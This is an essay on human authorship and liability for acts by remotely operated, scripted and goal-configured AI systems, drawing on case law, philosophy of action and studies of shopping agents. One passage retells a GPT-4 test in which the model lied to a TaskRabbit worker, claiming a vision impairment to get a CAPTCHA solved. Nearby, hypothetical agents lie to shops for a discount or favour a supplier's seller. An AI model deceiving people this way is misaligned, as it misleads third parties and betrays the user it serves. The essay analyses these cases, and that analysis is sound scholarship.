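# Human authorship of acts carried out by remotely operated and pre-programmed AI systems

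## What it means to be the author of a machine's act

Human authorship of machine acts is the question of whether something a machine does counts as the act of a person who steered it, programmed it or gave it a goal. It arises wherever people act at a distance, as when a surgeon guides a robot in another city, or in advance, as when an investor's software sells shares overnight. Courts, election officials and armed forces have rules for such cases, and philosophers have long argued about what it takes to act through something else. Until recently, someone who set a machine going had more or less laid down what it would do, but people now give software a goal and leave the steps to it.

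The *author* of an act is the person whose act it counts as, whoever or whatever carries it out. *Attribution* links a machine's action to a person, as in the step from "the computer sent an acceptance" to "the buyer accepted". A rule may attribute an action to someone for convenience, so that person may or may not be its author. *Liability* is the legal duty to bear the consequences of an act, usually by paying for them. Authorship, attribution and liability can fall on different people, though they tend to fall on the same person and are therefore easy to confuse. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, keeps attribution separate from liability in its model law on automated contracts.

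### Paying for what someone else did

In March 2008 a customer at the petrol station kiosk of a Morrisons supermarket in Birmingham asked whether the staff could print some documents from a USB stick. Amjid Khan, whose job was to look after the pumps and serve customers, refused and verbally abused him. Khan followed the man to his car, punched him, and kept punching and kicking him on the forecourt, ignoring a supervisor who told him to stop. Two courts held that Morrisons was not liable, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets plc* (2016). According to the court's press summary (2016), dealing with customers was Khan's job, and the attack followed from it in an unbroken sequence.

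Morrisons had to pay, but it is hard to see the beating as something Morrisons did. The court called Khan the wrongdoer and asked only whether the attack was connected enough to his job to make it just to hold his employer liable. It also quoted a lawyer from the reign of Henry IV, who argued that a servant's carelessness "cannot be said to be [the master's] act". Medieval judges generally concluded that the master owed nothing unless he had ordered or agreed to the misdeed. Around 1700 Chief Justice Holt found a way to make masters pay without disputing the lawyer's point. He reasoned that if someone had to lose by a servant's deceit, it should be the employer who trusted the servant and not a stranger. This reasoning justifies shifting the loss to the employer even if the deceit was entirely the servant's own.

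A majority of Australia's High Court has since explicitly separated two things that lawyers had both called vicarious liability. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024) summarises the ruling, which concerned abuse by a priest. When someone authorises another person to act for them, courts attribute the act itself to the person who authorised it. When an employee does wrong in the course of the job, courts attribute only the liability to the employer. English courts need not follow the ruling, but its distinction fits the Morrisons case well.

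A person can also be the author of a harm without being liable for it. Someone who breaks an attacker's arm in self-defence is the author of the injury but may owe nothing for it. So a ruling on who, if anyone, must pay for what a company's software did does not establish whether the company did it or whether the act had an author at all.

### One laptop, bought three ways

*Tele-operation* is controlling a machine from a distance while it acts. *Scripting* is fixing in advance what a machine will do in each specified condition. *Configuring* is giving a system a goal, limits and permissions and letting it choose the steps. The distinction between scripting and configuring is close to UNCITRAL's distinction between systems that perform predefined actions and AI systems that pursue predefined objectives.

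Suppose someone wants to buy a laptop. They could move the cursor on a distant computer and click, write the rule "buy this laptop if it falls below $900", or tell an *AI agent* (software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses the steps itself) to find and buy a good laptop. Four questions distinguish these three cases.

| | Tele-operation | Scripting | Configuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the laptop? | The buyer | The buyer | The AI agent, within any limits the buyer set |
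| When? | At the click | On writing the instruction, perhaps weeks before the sale | During the search, after the buyer gave the task |
| With what knowledge? | The page as it looks at that moment | The laptop and the market as they were on the day of writing | The buyer knows the request; only the agent has gone through the listings |
| Who could still stop it? | The buyer, up to the click | The buyer, until the price drops and sometimes for a short while after | The buyer, if the system asks before paying; otherwise the seller or payment firm, if the order breaks a limit |

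Distance alone has very little effect on who authored an act. A buyer's click is as much the buyer's own act when the signal travels five thousand kilometres as when it travels to the next room. If distance causes a problem, it is likely to be that the buyer is misinformed, because a slow connection can leave an old price on the screen.

Scripting looks almost as simple, and shops already offer it. Amazon lets customers in the United States tell its shopping assistant to "purchase this t-shirt when it's $15 or less", and the assistant pays by the customer's default method when the price drops that far. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, which tested the feature when the assistant was still called Rufus, found that the shopper first had to confirm the price and tick a box marked "Auto Buy", and then had 24 hours to cancel before the item shipped. The shopper chooses the item and the price,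 but nobody chooses the day. By the time a laptop falls below $900, a better model may be out or the buyer may have been given one, but the instruction only covers the price. The buyer can use the 24 hours to cancel only if they notice the order.

The answers change when the shopper gives the order to buy after the price drops. In an example from Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), a shopper researching a laptop sets a price alert, hears from an Echo speaker when the price drops, and then asks Alexa to buy the laptop. The laptop and the threshold could be the same as in the automatic version, but this shopper decides to buy on the day of the sale, with the information available that day, and Alexa buys nothing unless the shopper asks.

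A buyer who configures an AI agent no longer picks the object. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice can then vary. They showed AI models eight products at a time in a mock online shop and asked for a good one on behalf of a person who had given no particular requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. All three favoured products in the top row of the page, and telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had favoured the bottom row, but this changed to the top row when Google replaced it with the official release.

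Those models are old now, and their particular quirks may be gone. But someone who asks for "a good laptop" will still get one of several, and which one can depend on things the buyer neither knew about nor chose. The newest models in the experiment made almost no mistakes when the researchers named a budget, a colour or a brand, so the problem is confined to what the buyer leaves unspecified.

Other people can influence the choices that an instruction leaves to the agent. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite a seller's product description, and in a quarter of their experiments a single rewrite won the product a significantly larger share of the purchases. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, worry about the firm that supplies the AI agent. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because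 the firm has a deal with that seller. The purchase follows the instruction, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. The answer to "Who chose the object?" is then partly a company whose interests differ from the buyer's.

The payment system determines who could stop the purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical specification for purchases by AI agents, has two modes. In one, the buyer sees the finished order and approves it before any money moves. This is still some way from choosing the laptop, because the buyer sees what the agent found but not what it passed over. In the other mode, the buyer approves only a set of constraints, such as a price ceiling. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the user then leaves the session, and the agent assembles an order that it "believes" fits the task and completes the payment. The seller and the payment firm must reject an order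 that breaks a constraint, but nobody is responsible for rejecting a bad laptop that satisfies them all.

### Systems that can surprise their users

A *deterministic* system always gives the same output for the same input. UNCITRAL explains that the output of a *non-deterministic* system falls within a range of probabilities and may be impossible to predict in a particular case. The $900 rule is deterministic because it always triggers a purchase at a price of $899. An AI agent generally is not, because its language model produces text piece by piece and draws each piece from a probability distribution. Developers can set a model to always take the most probable piece, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercially served models give varying answers even then.

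Results can vary widely between runs of the same agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same set-ups on four tasks, including one from genetics and one from astronomy. In 42% of the combinations of task and set-up, some runs finished and others did not, with a range from 18% on one task to 72% on another. Among genuine attempts, differences between set-ups explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same set-up accounted for the other 53.9%. Within the range of set-ups tested, how a person configured the agent therefore mattered a little less than which run they got. None of the tasks involved shopping, and repeated runs on the genetics task agreed closely, so the figure should not be applied to buying laptops. The results do show that an agent given the same instruction twice can do two different jobs.

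*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent succeeds, and also whether it takes a similar path and runs up similar costs each time. An agent might buy the same laptop on two occasions but, on one of them, also open an account with a shop the buyer has never heard of. The question of whose act the purchase was then includes whose act it was to open the account.

I think a person can be the author of what a system does even if the system is non-deterministic. A roulette player is plainly the author of the bet, despite having no idea where the ball will land. Deterministic systems can surprise people too. If a seller mistypes a price, the $900 rule buys exactly as written, and the buyer may be astonished. Non-determinism weakens the buyer's knowledge because a trial run no longer shows what the real run will do.

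Many systems combine deterministic and non-deterministic parts. AP2 is designed for shopping agents that run on a non-deterministic language model, and it requires deterministic code to check the order against the buyer's constraints. A buyer who asks for a laptop under $900 can therefore be confident that the agent will stay below that price while having very little idea which laptop it will choose.

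### Two meanings of "agent"

In law an agent is a person. Riedl and Desai quote the standard American definition, under which one person, the *principal*, and another, the agent, both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, and so must act for the principal's benefit. An agent who exceeds the authority given may be liable to the principal. In one of their examples, an agent who may spend $100 on a courier but spends $150 might have to make up the $50.

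Computer scientists require much less of an agent. Riedl and Desai define an AI agent as an artificial entity that takes in information and acts on it in a loop, changing its environment in pursuit of an objective. Consent plays no part in this definition, and the agent need not work for anybody. A program that plays chess against itself could qualify, even though software cannot be made to feel the loss of $50.

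No instruction covers everything, whether it is given to a legal agent or an AI agent. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A human assistant would probably have guessed that the instruction to buy eggs didn't extend to paying that much, and the law lets a legal agent rely on what they reasonably understand the principal to want. Developers try to train AI agents to fill the gaps in a similar way. But because of this resemblance, using the word "agent" for both can mislead. Calling a piece of shopping software "your agent" already suggests that its purchases are yours, which is the point in dispute.

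### What each kind of evidence can answer

Philosophical arguments can test what makes something done through another thing one's own act, and whether choice, timing, knowledge and the power to stop are the right things to ask about. Contract and agency law address the narrower question of who is bound by a deal that a machine made. Court rulings on harm, computer access and creative works show how judges treat real facts, although a judge can often decide who pays without deciding whose act it was, as in the Morrisons case. Rules for signing and voting show how much of a choice an institution lets a person fix in advance or leave to somebody else. Military doctrine shows what armed forces require of commanders and operators when the act is a killing. Those requirements may not be the same as "meaningful human control", the real and informed human influence over the use of force that campaigners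 against autonomous weapons demand.

Experiments test whether people cheat more, or feel less responsible, when a machine carries out their wishes. These results cannot settle authorship by themselves, because a person can feel no responsibility for something that was entirely their doing. Rules tend to assume that the person who is supposed to be able to stop a machine can see what it is doing in time. Records of remote driving, tele-operated robots and AI agents at work provide evidence on whether that assumption holds.

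## Philosophical arguments about acting through something else

Philosophers have variously proposed that a distant or delayed act could be a person's own because the person authorized it, intended it, guided it while it happened, or planned it beforehand. Most of these proposals concern people acting through other people or moving their own limbs. Some apply to machines better than others, and a purchase made by an AI system can count as a person's own act under one proposal but not under another.

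### Giving someone authority

In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) called someone who speaks or acts for another person the *actor*, and the person who "owns" what the actor does the *author*. He called the right to do something *authority*, and reasoned that someone who has this right can license another person to do it. An actor who makes an agreement by authority is using the author's right, so the agreement binds the author "no less than if he had made it himself", but only as far as the actor's commission extends. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the actor alone is the author.

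By this reasoning, a buyer who authorises a purchase below $900 is the author of a purchase at $850, even if the laptop is a poor one, but not of a purchase at $950. If software made the $950 purchase, Hobbes's rule would make the software the author. But Hobbes also held that "things inanimate cannot be authors", so the purchase would have no author. He allowed that an overseer could act for an inanimate thing, such as a hospital or a bridge, but had no reason to consider an inanimate thing that acts for a person.

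Hobbes also leaves largely unexplained how one person's signature can be another person's sale. Ludwig (2017) explains this in *Proxy Agency* using chess. The rules of chess specify how a king moves, but not which object is the king. Almost any object will do, as long as both players treat it as the king. Ludwig calls a function that depends on this kind of acceptance a *status function*. Banknotes and borders have status functions too. Judges and spokespeople have a *status role*, which is a status function that someone can fulfil only by exercising their own agency.

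Suppose someone who wants to sell a house while abroad gives a friend a power of attorney, which puts the friend in a status role. The buyer must understand what a power of attorney is and know that the friend has one. When the friend signs the papers, the signature counts as completing the sale because everyone involved accepts the arrangement. The owner's authorisation is not merely one of the sale's causes, because without it the signature would not be a sale. Ludwig compares this to colouring a wall by painting it blue, where the painting does not cause the colouring but constitutes it. The owner can therefore say, "He signs the documents, but I sell the house."

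Authorisation works only for acts that depend on social rules, like selling, hiring or filing for bankruptcy. Ludwig points out that you cannot butter your bread by having someone else butter it for you, though you may have caused the buttering. Likewise, if a robot knocks down a bystander, no convention turns the robot's movement into its user's act. Authorisation is therefore a promising test of authorship for purchases and votes, but a poor one for physical harm.

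Ludwig also discusses proxies who have discretion. An investor who gives someone a power of attorney to invest as they see fit buys and sells shares through that person, but does not intentionally buy the particular shares that person chooses. A buyer who configures an AI agent to buy a laptop seems to be in the same position. They bought the laptop the agent chose, but they intentionally bought only *a* laptop. When a guardian manages the family shares for a child, the guardian acts for the child, but nobody says that the child is trading, because the child never authorised anything. If a phone came with a shopping assistant already switched on, and it started buying things before the owner had agreed to it, the owner would be closer to the child than to the investor.

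Tele-operation does not require an account of acting through something else, since a buyer who clicks places the order personally. A script resembles the simplest kind of spokesperson, who reads out a message word for word. Configuring software resembles investing through a human proxy, provided that software can fill the proxy's role.

### Whether software can be a proxy

*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026), an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that a proxy must be an agent in the philosophical sense, meaning something that can act intentionally on its own decisions. It starts from the claim that every act by proxy consists of two events, the principal's authorisation and the proxy's execution, and that each party does its own part intentionally. The proxy also takes on a role with duties, which it has to accept, whereas a piece of paper can become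 money without accepting anything. A dog can do none of this, so it cannot be a proxy. Its owner may have to pay for what it destroys, but the dog did not destroy it on the owner's behalf.

If AI systems are not agents in this sense, their users might still be using them as instruments, like pens. Writing with a pen is entirely the writer's own act, so users would be authors of more than if they had acted through a human proxy. Garcia-Godinez holds that a proxy who exceeds the power they were given becomes the author of the act and owes compensation. A pen cannot exceed its power, so authorship would stay with its user.

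Or the user might be like the owner of the dog, who bears the consequences of something that was not their act. Garcia-Godinez calls this "ownership" as opposed to authorship, which is confusing because Hobbes's author is the person who owns the act. Australia's High Court drew a similar distinction between attributing an act to someone and attributing only the liability for it.

A pen is a good model for tele-operation and scripting, but neither a pen nor a dog is a very good model for configuring an AI system. A configured system can compare laptops and order one for its user. A pen makes no choices, and a dog makes choices but cannot place an order that a shop would accept as its owner's.

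Ludwig's theory leaves room for something in between, because objects can have status functions without being agents. *Proxy Assertion* mentions the lantern that the sexton of a Boston church hung in the belfry to tell Paul Revere that the British were coming by land. The lantern carried that message because people had arranged the signal beforehand, and the arrangement didn't require the lantern to be capable of consent. Similarly, if shops and their customers accept a certain program's orders as the customer's, those orders can count as the customer's whether or not the program has intentions. But the sexton knew what the lantern meant when he hung it, whereas an AI agent composes the order itself. The arrangement can therefore explain why the order is the customer's without showing that the customer chose what is in it.

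One could also reject the demand for a real agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a status that communities confer, regardless of what an entity is like inside. It suggests separating the rights and responsibilities that make up personhood, so that an AI system could make contracts or face sanctions without a decision about whether it is conscious. On this approach, a community could declare some AI systems to be proxies. Garcia-Godinez could reply that a community can declare that software holds a role, but that this does not make the software accept the role.

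The strength of that reply depends on what acceptance requires, which is unclear. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers have usually taken human intentional action as their model, and that this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. An AI system could be an agent of some simpler kind and still be unable to take on a duty.

A proxy with authority can still do something that does not seem to be the principal's act. Altner and Rachar (2024), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on group agency, summarise the philosopher Grace Paterson's argument that principals are responsible just as if they had acted themselves when the proxy has authority and acts in a way that is coherent from the principal's perspective. The second condition helps with the case of the shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. The user had authorised the bot to buy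 eggs and may have set no price limit, but the purchase made no sense from the user's perspective. Hobbes could deny that the purchase was the user's act only if the bot had breached its commission, which it may not have done.

### Intention, and getting what one wanted by the wrong route

Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. Davidson held that these are four descriptions of one act, though the man turned on the light intentionally and alerted the prowler unintentionally. For Davidson, what the man did counts as an act because it was "intentional under some description", a phrase of his that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

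Joel Feinberg had noticed that we can stretch or squeeze such descriptions like an accordion. We can say that the man moved his finger, or include the consequences and say that he alerted a prowler. Davidson concluded that people never do more than move their bodies, and that the rest is up to nature. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, objects that bodies are part of nature too. A paralysed patient can try to lift an arm and find that it does not move, so McGinn thinks it might be more accurate to say that we never do more than try. On either view, the person's own contribution ends very early, even for someone standing next to the light.

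The accordion effect supports machine users who want credit for what their machines do. A surgeon who moves a control in one city has made an incision in another, and someone who writes the $900 rule has bought a laptop when the price drops six weeks later. The effect applies equally well across distance and time, but less easily across another person's free choice. If the prowler runs off and knocks over a neighbour, few people would say that the man at the switch knocked over the neighbour. Lawyers call the prowler's choice an intervening act. The accordion effect alone doesn't determine whether an AI agent's choice of laptop is more like the wiring or more like the prowler's choice.

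On Davidson's account, a person can also be the author of something they did not do on purpose. Someone who deliberately empties a cup of coffee onto the floor, thinking it is tea, is the author of spilling the coffee even though they did not mean to spill coffee. In the same way, if a buyer asks an AI agent to make a purchase and it opens an account with a shop the buyer doesn't know, the buyer might have opened the account by typing the request, but not intentionally.

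*Freedom to Act* (1973) raises a serious difficulty for Davidson's own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He realises that he could let go, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause what he wants, but he does not drop the man intentionally. In another of Davidson's examples, a would-be killer shoots at his victim and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. His intention causes the death, but it seems wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally. Philosophers call these *deviant causal chains*. Davidson doubted that anyone could specify how an intention must cause an act for the act to be intentional.

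The climber's kind of deviance, between the mind and the hand, matters little for machines, because people who type instructions usually mean to type them. The example of the pigs matters a great deal, and a natural response to it is that the result must come about roughly as the person planned. This response works fairly well for tele-operation and scripting. A surgeon intends to make a particular cut with a particular movement. A price rule sets out the plan, so we can check whether the purchase followed it. If a bug sent the order on the same afternoon that the price happened to fall, the buyer would have the right laptop at the right price, but we could see that the rule had not caused the order.

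Someone who configures an AI agent has no such plan to compare with, because the point of using an agent is to leave the steps open. Suppose a buyer asks for a certain laptop for less than $900, and the agent gets it for $880 by falsely telling the shop that the buyer is a student. If the buyer's plan was "by whatever steps it takes", the lie fits the plan, and nothing the agent does to get the laptop could ever be deviant. If the plan has to include the actual steps, the lie was not in it, but neither was anything else the agent did, so the buyer is not the author of any purchase. Both answers seem wrong. This problem is worse than the one with the pigs, because everyone agrees that the pigs were not part of the plan.

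*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) retells a real case of this kind, from a test of GPT-4, a model long since superseded. Testers at the Alignment Research Center wanted the model to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and suggested hiring a worker through TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the testers prompted the model to reason, and it produced the thought that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers got the result they had asked for through a lie that no one had dictated, but the model did not arrive at the method entirely on its own, because they had suggested TaskRabbit and prompted it to reason.

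A better standard is probably whether the person would recognise the route as a way of doing what they asked. Someone who hires a decorator has no view about the brushstrokes, but would be surprised to learn that the decorator stole the paint. By this standard, the buyer is the author of an ordinary purchase at $880 but not of the lie. However, the standard depends on what the buyer would have said about methods they may never have considered. It also lets people avoid authorship by not thinking about methods. A buyer who has seen an agent lie for discounts, and sends it out again without forbidding it, can hardly be surprised by the next lie. And the same instruction may lead to an honest purchase on one run of the agent and a dishonest one on another.

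### Power that nobody uses

In *The Problem of Action*, Harry Frankfurt (1978) argued that whether a movement is an action depends on how the person is related to it while it is going on. Davidson and others had tried to tell actions from mere movements by their causes. Frankfurt imagined a man at a party who intends to spill his drink as a signal to his confederates, but is so nervous about it that his hand shakes and the drink spills. The intention causes the spill, but the man is not guiding his hand, so he does not act. For the same reason, the climber does not act when his grip on the rope loosens.

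A person can guide something without constant effort. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver may be satisfied with the speed and direction and never intervene, but still guides the car because he or she is prepared to intervene and able to do so more or less effectively.

Tele-operation passes this test while the connection is good but fails when the picture arrives too late for the operator to correct anything. A price rule that fires while the buyer is asleep fails, though a buyer who sees Amazon's notice and lets the 24 hours run out is arguably coasting. A configured AI agent passes if its user watches it work and can stop it. Surprisingly, then, a closely watched agent that chooses the laptop itself is more under its user's guidance than a simple rule that names the exact laptop. Ranking the two by who chose the laptop would reverse the order.

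An unused power to intervene does not seem to be enough for authorship. The person who has that power must already be pursuing the result. Every passenger on a train with an emergency handle can stop the train, and some may be prepared to, but they are not driving it. Frankfurt's driver is different because the driver is using the car to get somewhere and took it down that hill. Similarly, a bystander who could have cancelled someone else's laptop order, and did not, may deserve criticism but did not buy the laptop.

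The power to intervene also has to be real. Frankfurt's conditions exclude a sleeping driver, who has a brake within reach but is not prepared to use it. It is less clear whether they exclude an alert supervisor whose AI agent takes hundreds of steps while its log scrolls past. She is willing to step in and has a button that works, but she would notice only certain mistakes. A defender of Frankfurt can say that people guide some aspects of a process and not others. The supervisor might guide how much the agent spends, because she would notice a large payment, but not which shops it considers. That seems right, but it means that "she could have stopped it" is never a complete answer, because it also matters what she could have seen and how long she had. Whether she *felt* in control is a separate question, and psychologists can measure that feeling in people who control very little.

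Authorship does not always require guidance either. Someone who plants a time bomb and boards a plane has no further influence on the bomb, but the explosion is still their doing. Frankfurt was explaining how people move their bodies, and the bomber did guide their hands while setting the timer. A person who writes a price rule guides their typing in the same way. Whatever makes the later purchase theirs must come from what they decided when they wrote the rule.

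### Decisions made in advance

*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) gives an account of what such decisions do. An intention settles what a person will do, which even a strong desire does not. Because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, they decide some things in advance, stop deliberating about them unless something important comes up, and arrange other plans around them. Their plans are usually partial. For example, someone can decide in March to visit Boston in May and choose the train later. People can also adopt policies for recurring situations, such as always wearing a seat belt.

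The $900 rule looks very much like such a policy. Someone who decides in March to buy the laptop once it is cheap enough, then sees the price in May and clicks without rethinking, is carrying out their own plan. The purchase seems no less theirs if a program does the clicking.

But a program that runs a plan cannot reconsider it as a person would. Someone who decided in March to buy a laptop would normally drop the plan if they were given one in April. It was reasonable for them to stop thinking about the question in March partly because they would reconsider if something like this happened. The program would still buy the laptop unless the buyer remembered the rule and turned it off.

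The standard example of refusing to reopen a decision is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. He did beg, and they tightened the ropes. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (Elster, 1979) made this the model for discussions of *self-binding*, in which people restrict their own later choices. Most people think the crew carried out Ulysses' will, even though he was demanding the opposite at the time.

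It matters that Ulysses had predicted this exact change of mind and decided beforehand that it should not count. Suppose instead that a storm had driven the ship towards the rocks, and he had shouted to be untied so that he could help steer. The crew, with wax in their ears, would still have tightened the ropes, but it would be strange to call that his decision, since he had never considered a storm. An earlier decision seems to keep its authority over changes that the person foresaw and meant to override, and to have much less over changes that undercut the reason for making it. The $900 rule would then keep its authority over the second thoughts of a buyer who set it up because they know they always dither, but have much less over those of a buyer who has since been given a laptop for their birthday.

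An unforeseen event between an instruction and its execution is not enough to cancel authorship. Such events almost always occur, so if they were enough, nobody could count as having posted a letter. Most of them, though, have nothing to do with the reason for the instruction. The buyer also took a known risk by not giving the rule an expiry date or asking for a confirmation. The birthday purchase is therefore still the buyer's act, in the way that spilling the coffee was the spiller's. The buyer bought a second laptop but did not intend it to be a second one. Unless they remembered the rule and had a chance to cancel it, their failure to do so does not show that they still wanted the laptop.

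Bratman's theory fits configuring in that it allows people to decide on an end and leave the means for later. But in Bratman's examples, the same person later chooses the means, for their own reasons. When an AI model picks a watch partly because it was in the top row of the page, that part of the plan does not come from the buyer's reasons. The buyer could decide to leave the choice to luck, as people do when they toss a coin, but someone who asks for "a good one" has not decided that.

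### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict it and had enough control over it. A machine that learns can change its own behaviour in use and do things that neither its maker nor its user could predict or control. It would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions. Matthias called this the *responsibility gap*.

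Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes at length Matthias's example of a lift that learns an office building's traffic patterns to shorten waiting times. The lift leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer may be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he distinguishes this from responsibility for what the lift did that day.

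The lift example is not very disturbing. Löhr reports that critics such as Tigard and Köhler doubt whether such cases involve a gap at all, because things sometimes go wrong without anyone being at fault. That answer is much harder to accept in the case Robert Sparrow (2007) chose for *Killer Robots*, where an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Sparrow considers whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible. He compares blaming the programmer of a truly autonomous machine to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer, he argues, did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice, and the machine cannot be punished in any sense that would satisfy us. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong because somebody has to be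 answerable for killing in war.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm (2018) replies that Sparrow's machine is more independent than real ones. Military robots and self-driving cars act under the supervision and authority of people who set their goals, watch how they perform, and can stop or change them. Nyholm describes this as a collaboration in which the machine is the subordinate, and says we should look for responsibility among the humans in charge. This seems right about most actual systems, but several people can share control. When an AI model chooses a laptop for a buyer, the buyer sets the goal, but the company behind the model can change how it chooses, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the buyer may have no reason to notice. Nyholm gives good reason to think some human is responsible, but it can still be very hard to say which one.

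Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander decides whether to deploy the weapon, and commanders of human soldiers do not directly control their soldiers' movements either. Himmelreich argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

Garcia-Godinez argues that a principal and a proxy can each be fully to blame for what they did together, as each member of a gang can be for a killing. If so, replacing a human soldier with a machine, which takes no blame, removes one guilty party without making the commander any less guilty. It also removes someone who might have refused an unlawful order.

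Calderonio goes further and denies that the machine acts at all. In the thought experiment that gives *The Start Button Problem* its title, a fully automated factory builds a car each time a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, so the robots adapt the design and produce a working car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio admits that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for this car, but argues that the robots did not decide anything. They carried out a program that allowed for adaptation, and they would have done nothing if nobody had pressed the button.

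Calderonio answers the objection that people need triggers too by arguing that someone whose alarm goes off can stay in bed, whereas the factory cannot decline to start. If a programmer added code that made it refuse at random, the refusal would express the programmer's will, not the factory's. Calderonio also argues that pressing the button is only activation, not delegation, because delegation normally requires some acceptance from the other side. Garcia-Godinez gives a similar reason for saying that a dog cannot be a proxy.

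Calderonio then returns to Sparrow's commander. The commander chose to activate the weapon, knowing that an autonomous weapon might make mistakes, so we can blame the commander for the deaths. The activation was the last relevant human decision before the deaths.

Even if Calderonio is right that machines are not agents, that alone does not show that the person who operated or programmed a machine is the author of what it does. An avalanche is not an agent either, but if a skier sets one off, we still have to ask what the skier knew and whether the slope was closed before calling the skier the author.

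It can also be hard to identify which human act counts as pressing the button. With the $900 rule, the falling price triggers the purchase, and nobody does anything that day. A company's software might start every morning because of a setting a former employee chose years ago. Calderonio can trace each run back to a human decision, but the older that decision is, the less the person who made it is likely to have known about what the software would be doing now.

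The commander's knowledge is also too general for Calderonio's argument. Knowing that a weapon will sometimes make mistakes is different from knowing that it will bomb these soldiers. The general knowledge is enough to blame the commander for taking the risk, and the blame could be very serious if the risk was bad enough. But Matthias already accepted something similar about the lift's manufacturer. He and Calderonio could agree that the commander was reckless and still disagree about whether the killing was the commander's act. Calderonio later suggests that the argument could close the gap for moral responsibility too, but the earlier claim that it may narrow the gap without entirely closing it is fairer.

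Speech raises a version of the problem that is harder to dismiss as an accident. Löhr points out that a speaker who makes a promise owes something to a particular listener. If a company's chatbot promises a customer a refund, the customer seems to be owed something, and the chatbot cannot owe it. Löhr doubts that treating the chatbot as the company's proxy solves the problem, because people who deal with chatbots cannot make sense of the exchange without treating the chatbot itself as the speaker. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that what a machine "asserts" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. A company could do that in advance by committing to honour whatever its chatbot promises.

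A legislature could also impose such a duty on the company. Löhr notes that we would then say the law had filled the gap, which implies that there was one. The law would settle who owes the refund without showing that the company had made the promise.

Philosophers can use conceptual argument to expose bad inferences, such as the step from "the machine is not an agent" to "the user did it", or from "she could have stopped it" to "it was her act". Establishing how long a supervisor had to react, or what a commander knew about the weapon's record, requires evidence. But Matthias and Himmelreich could agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether its commander had enough control, because they differ over how much control fairness requires before we may blame someone. No further measurement would show which of them is right, and people who have to decide actual cases cannot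 wait for them to agree.

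## Contract law and agency law on programmed machines

Before shipping an order from a customer's program, a shop needs to know whether the order binds the customer. It can usually find the answer in contract law, even if philosophers never agree on how much control authorship requires. Judges developed many of the rules for human intermediaries, and courts and legislators have since had to decide which of those rules also suit programs.

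### How a legal agent binds a principal

Once someone has agreed to act for a principal and under the principal's control, what they may do depends on their *actual authority*, the authority the principal has given them. Some of it is express, such as an instruction to send a document overnight. The rest is implied, because instructions leave out details. In an example from Riedl and Desai, the principal allows up to $100 and wants delivery by 10 a.m., but doesn't name a courier. The postal service charges $75 and UPS charges $95. An agent who picks UPS because the post has been unreliable has probably stayed within their authority, even though the postal service was cheaper.

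Legal agents can also bind a principal without actual authority if they have *apparent authority*, which must rest on something the principal said or did. Suppose a company makes someone its vice-president of operations, gives them business cards with that title, and privately forbids them to sign large contracts. If they sign a large contract with a supplier anyway, the supplier can probably hold the company to it, because the company made it look as though they could sign. A stranger who printed their own business cards would not have apparent authority, because the company did nothing to suggest they could sign.

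Hobbes held that someone who only pretends to have authority is the sole author of the deal, but the law of apparent authority binds a company even to a contract it had expressly forbidden. This rule protects commerce because, as Riedl and Desai point out, other people would stop dealing with agents if principals could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones.

The supplier may also have a claim against the agent. Someone who makes a deal for a principal implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so, and the supplier can sue them for any loss if they don't. An agent who makes a deal without mentioning the principal may have to pay for it personally. So when a human agent exceeds their authority, the supplier can generally pursue either the principal or the agent.

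### Programs as instruments

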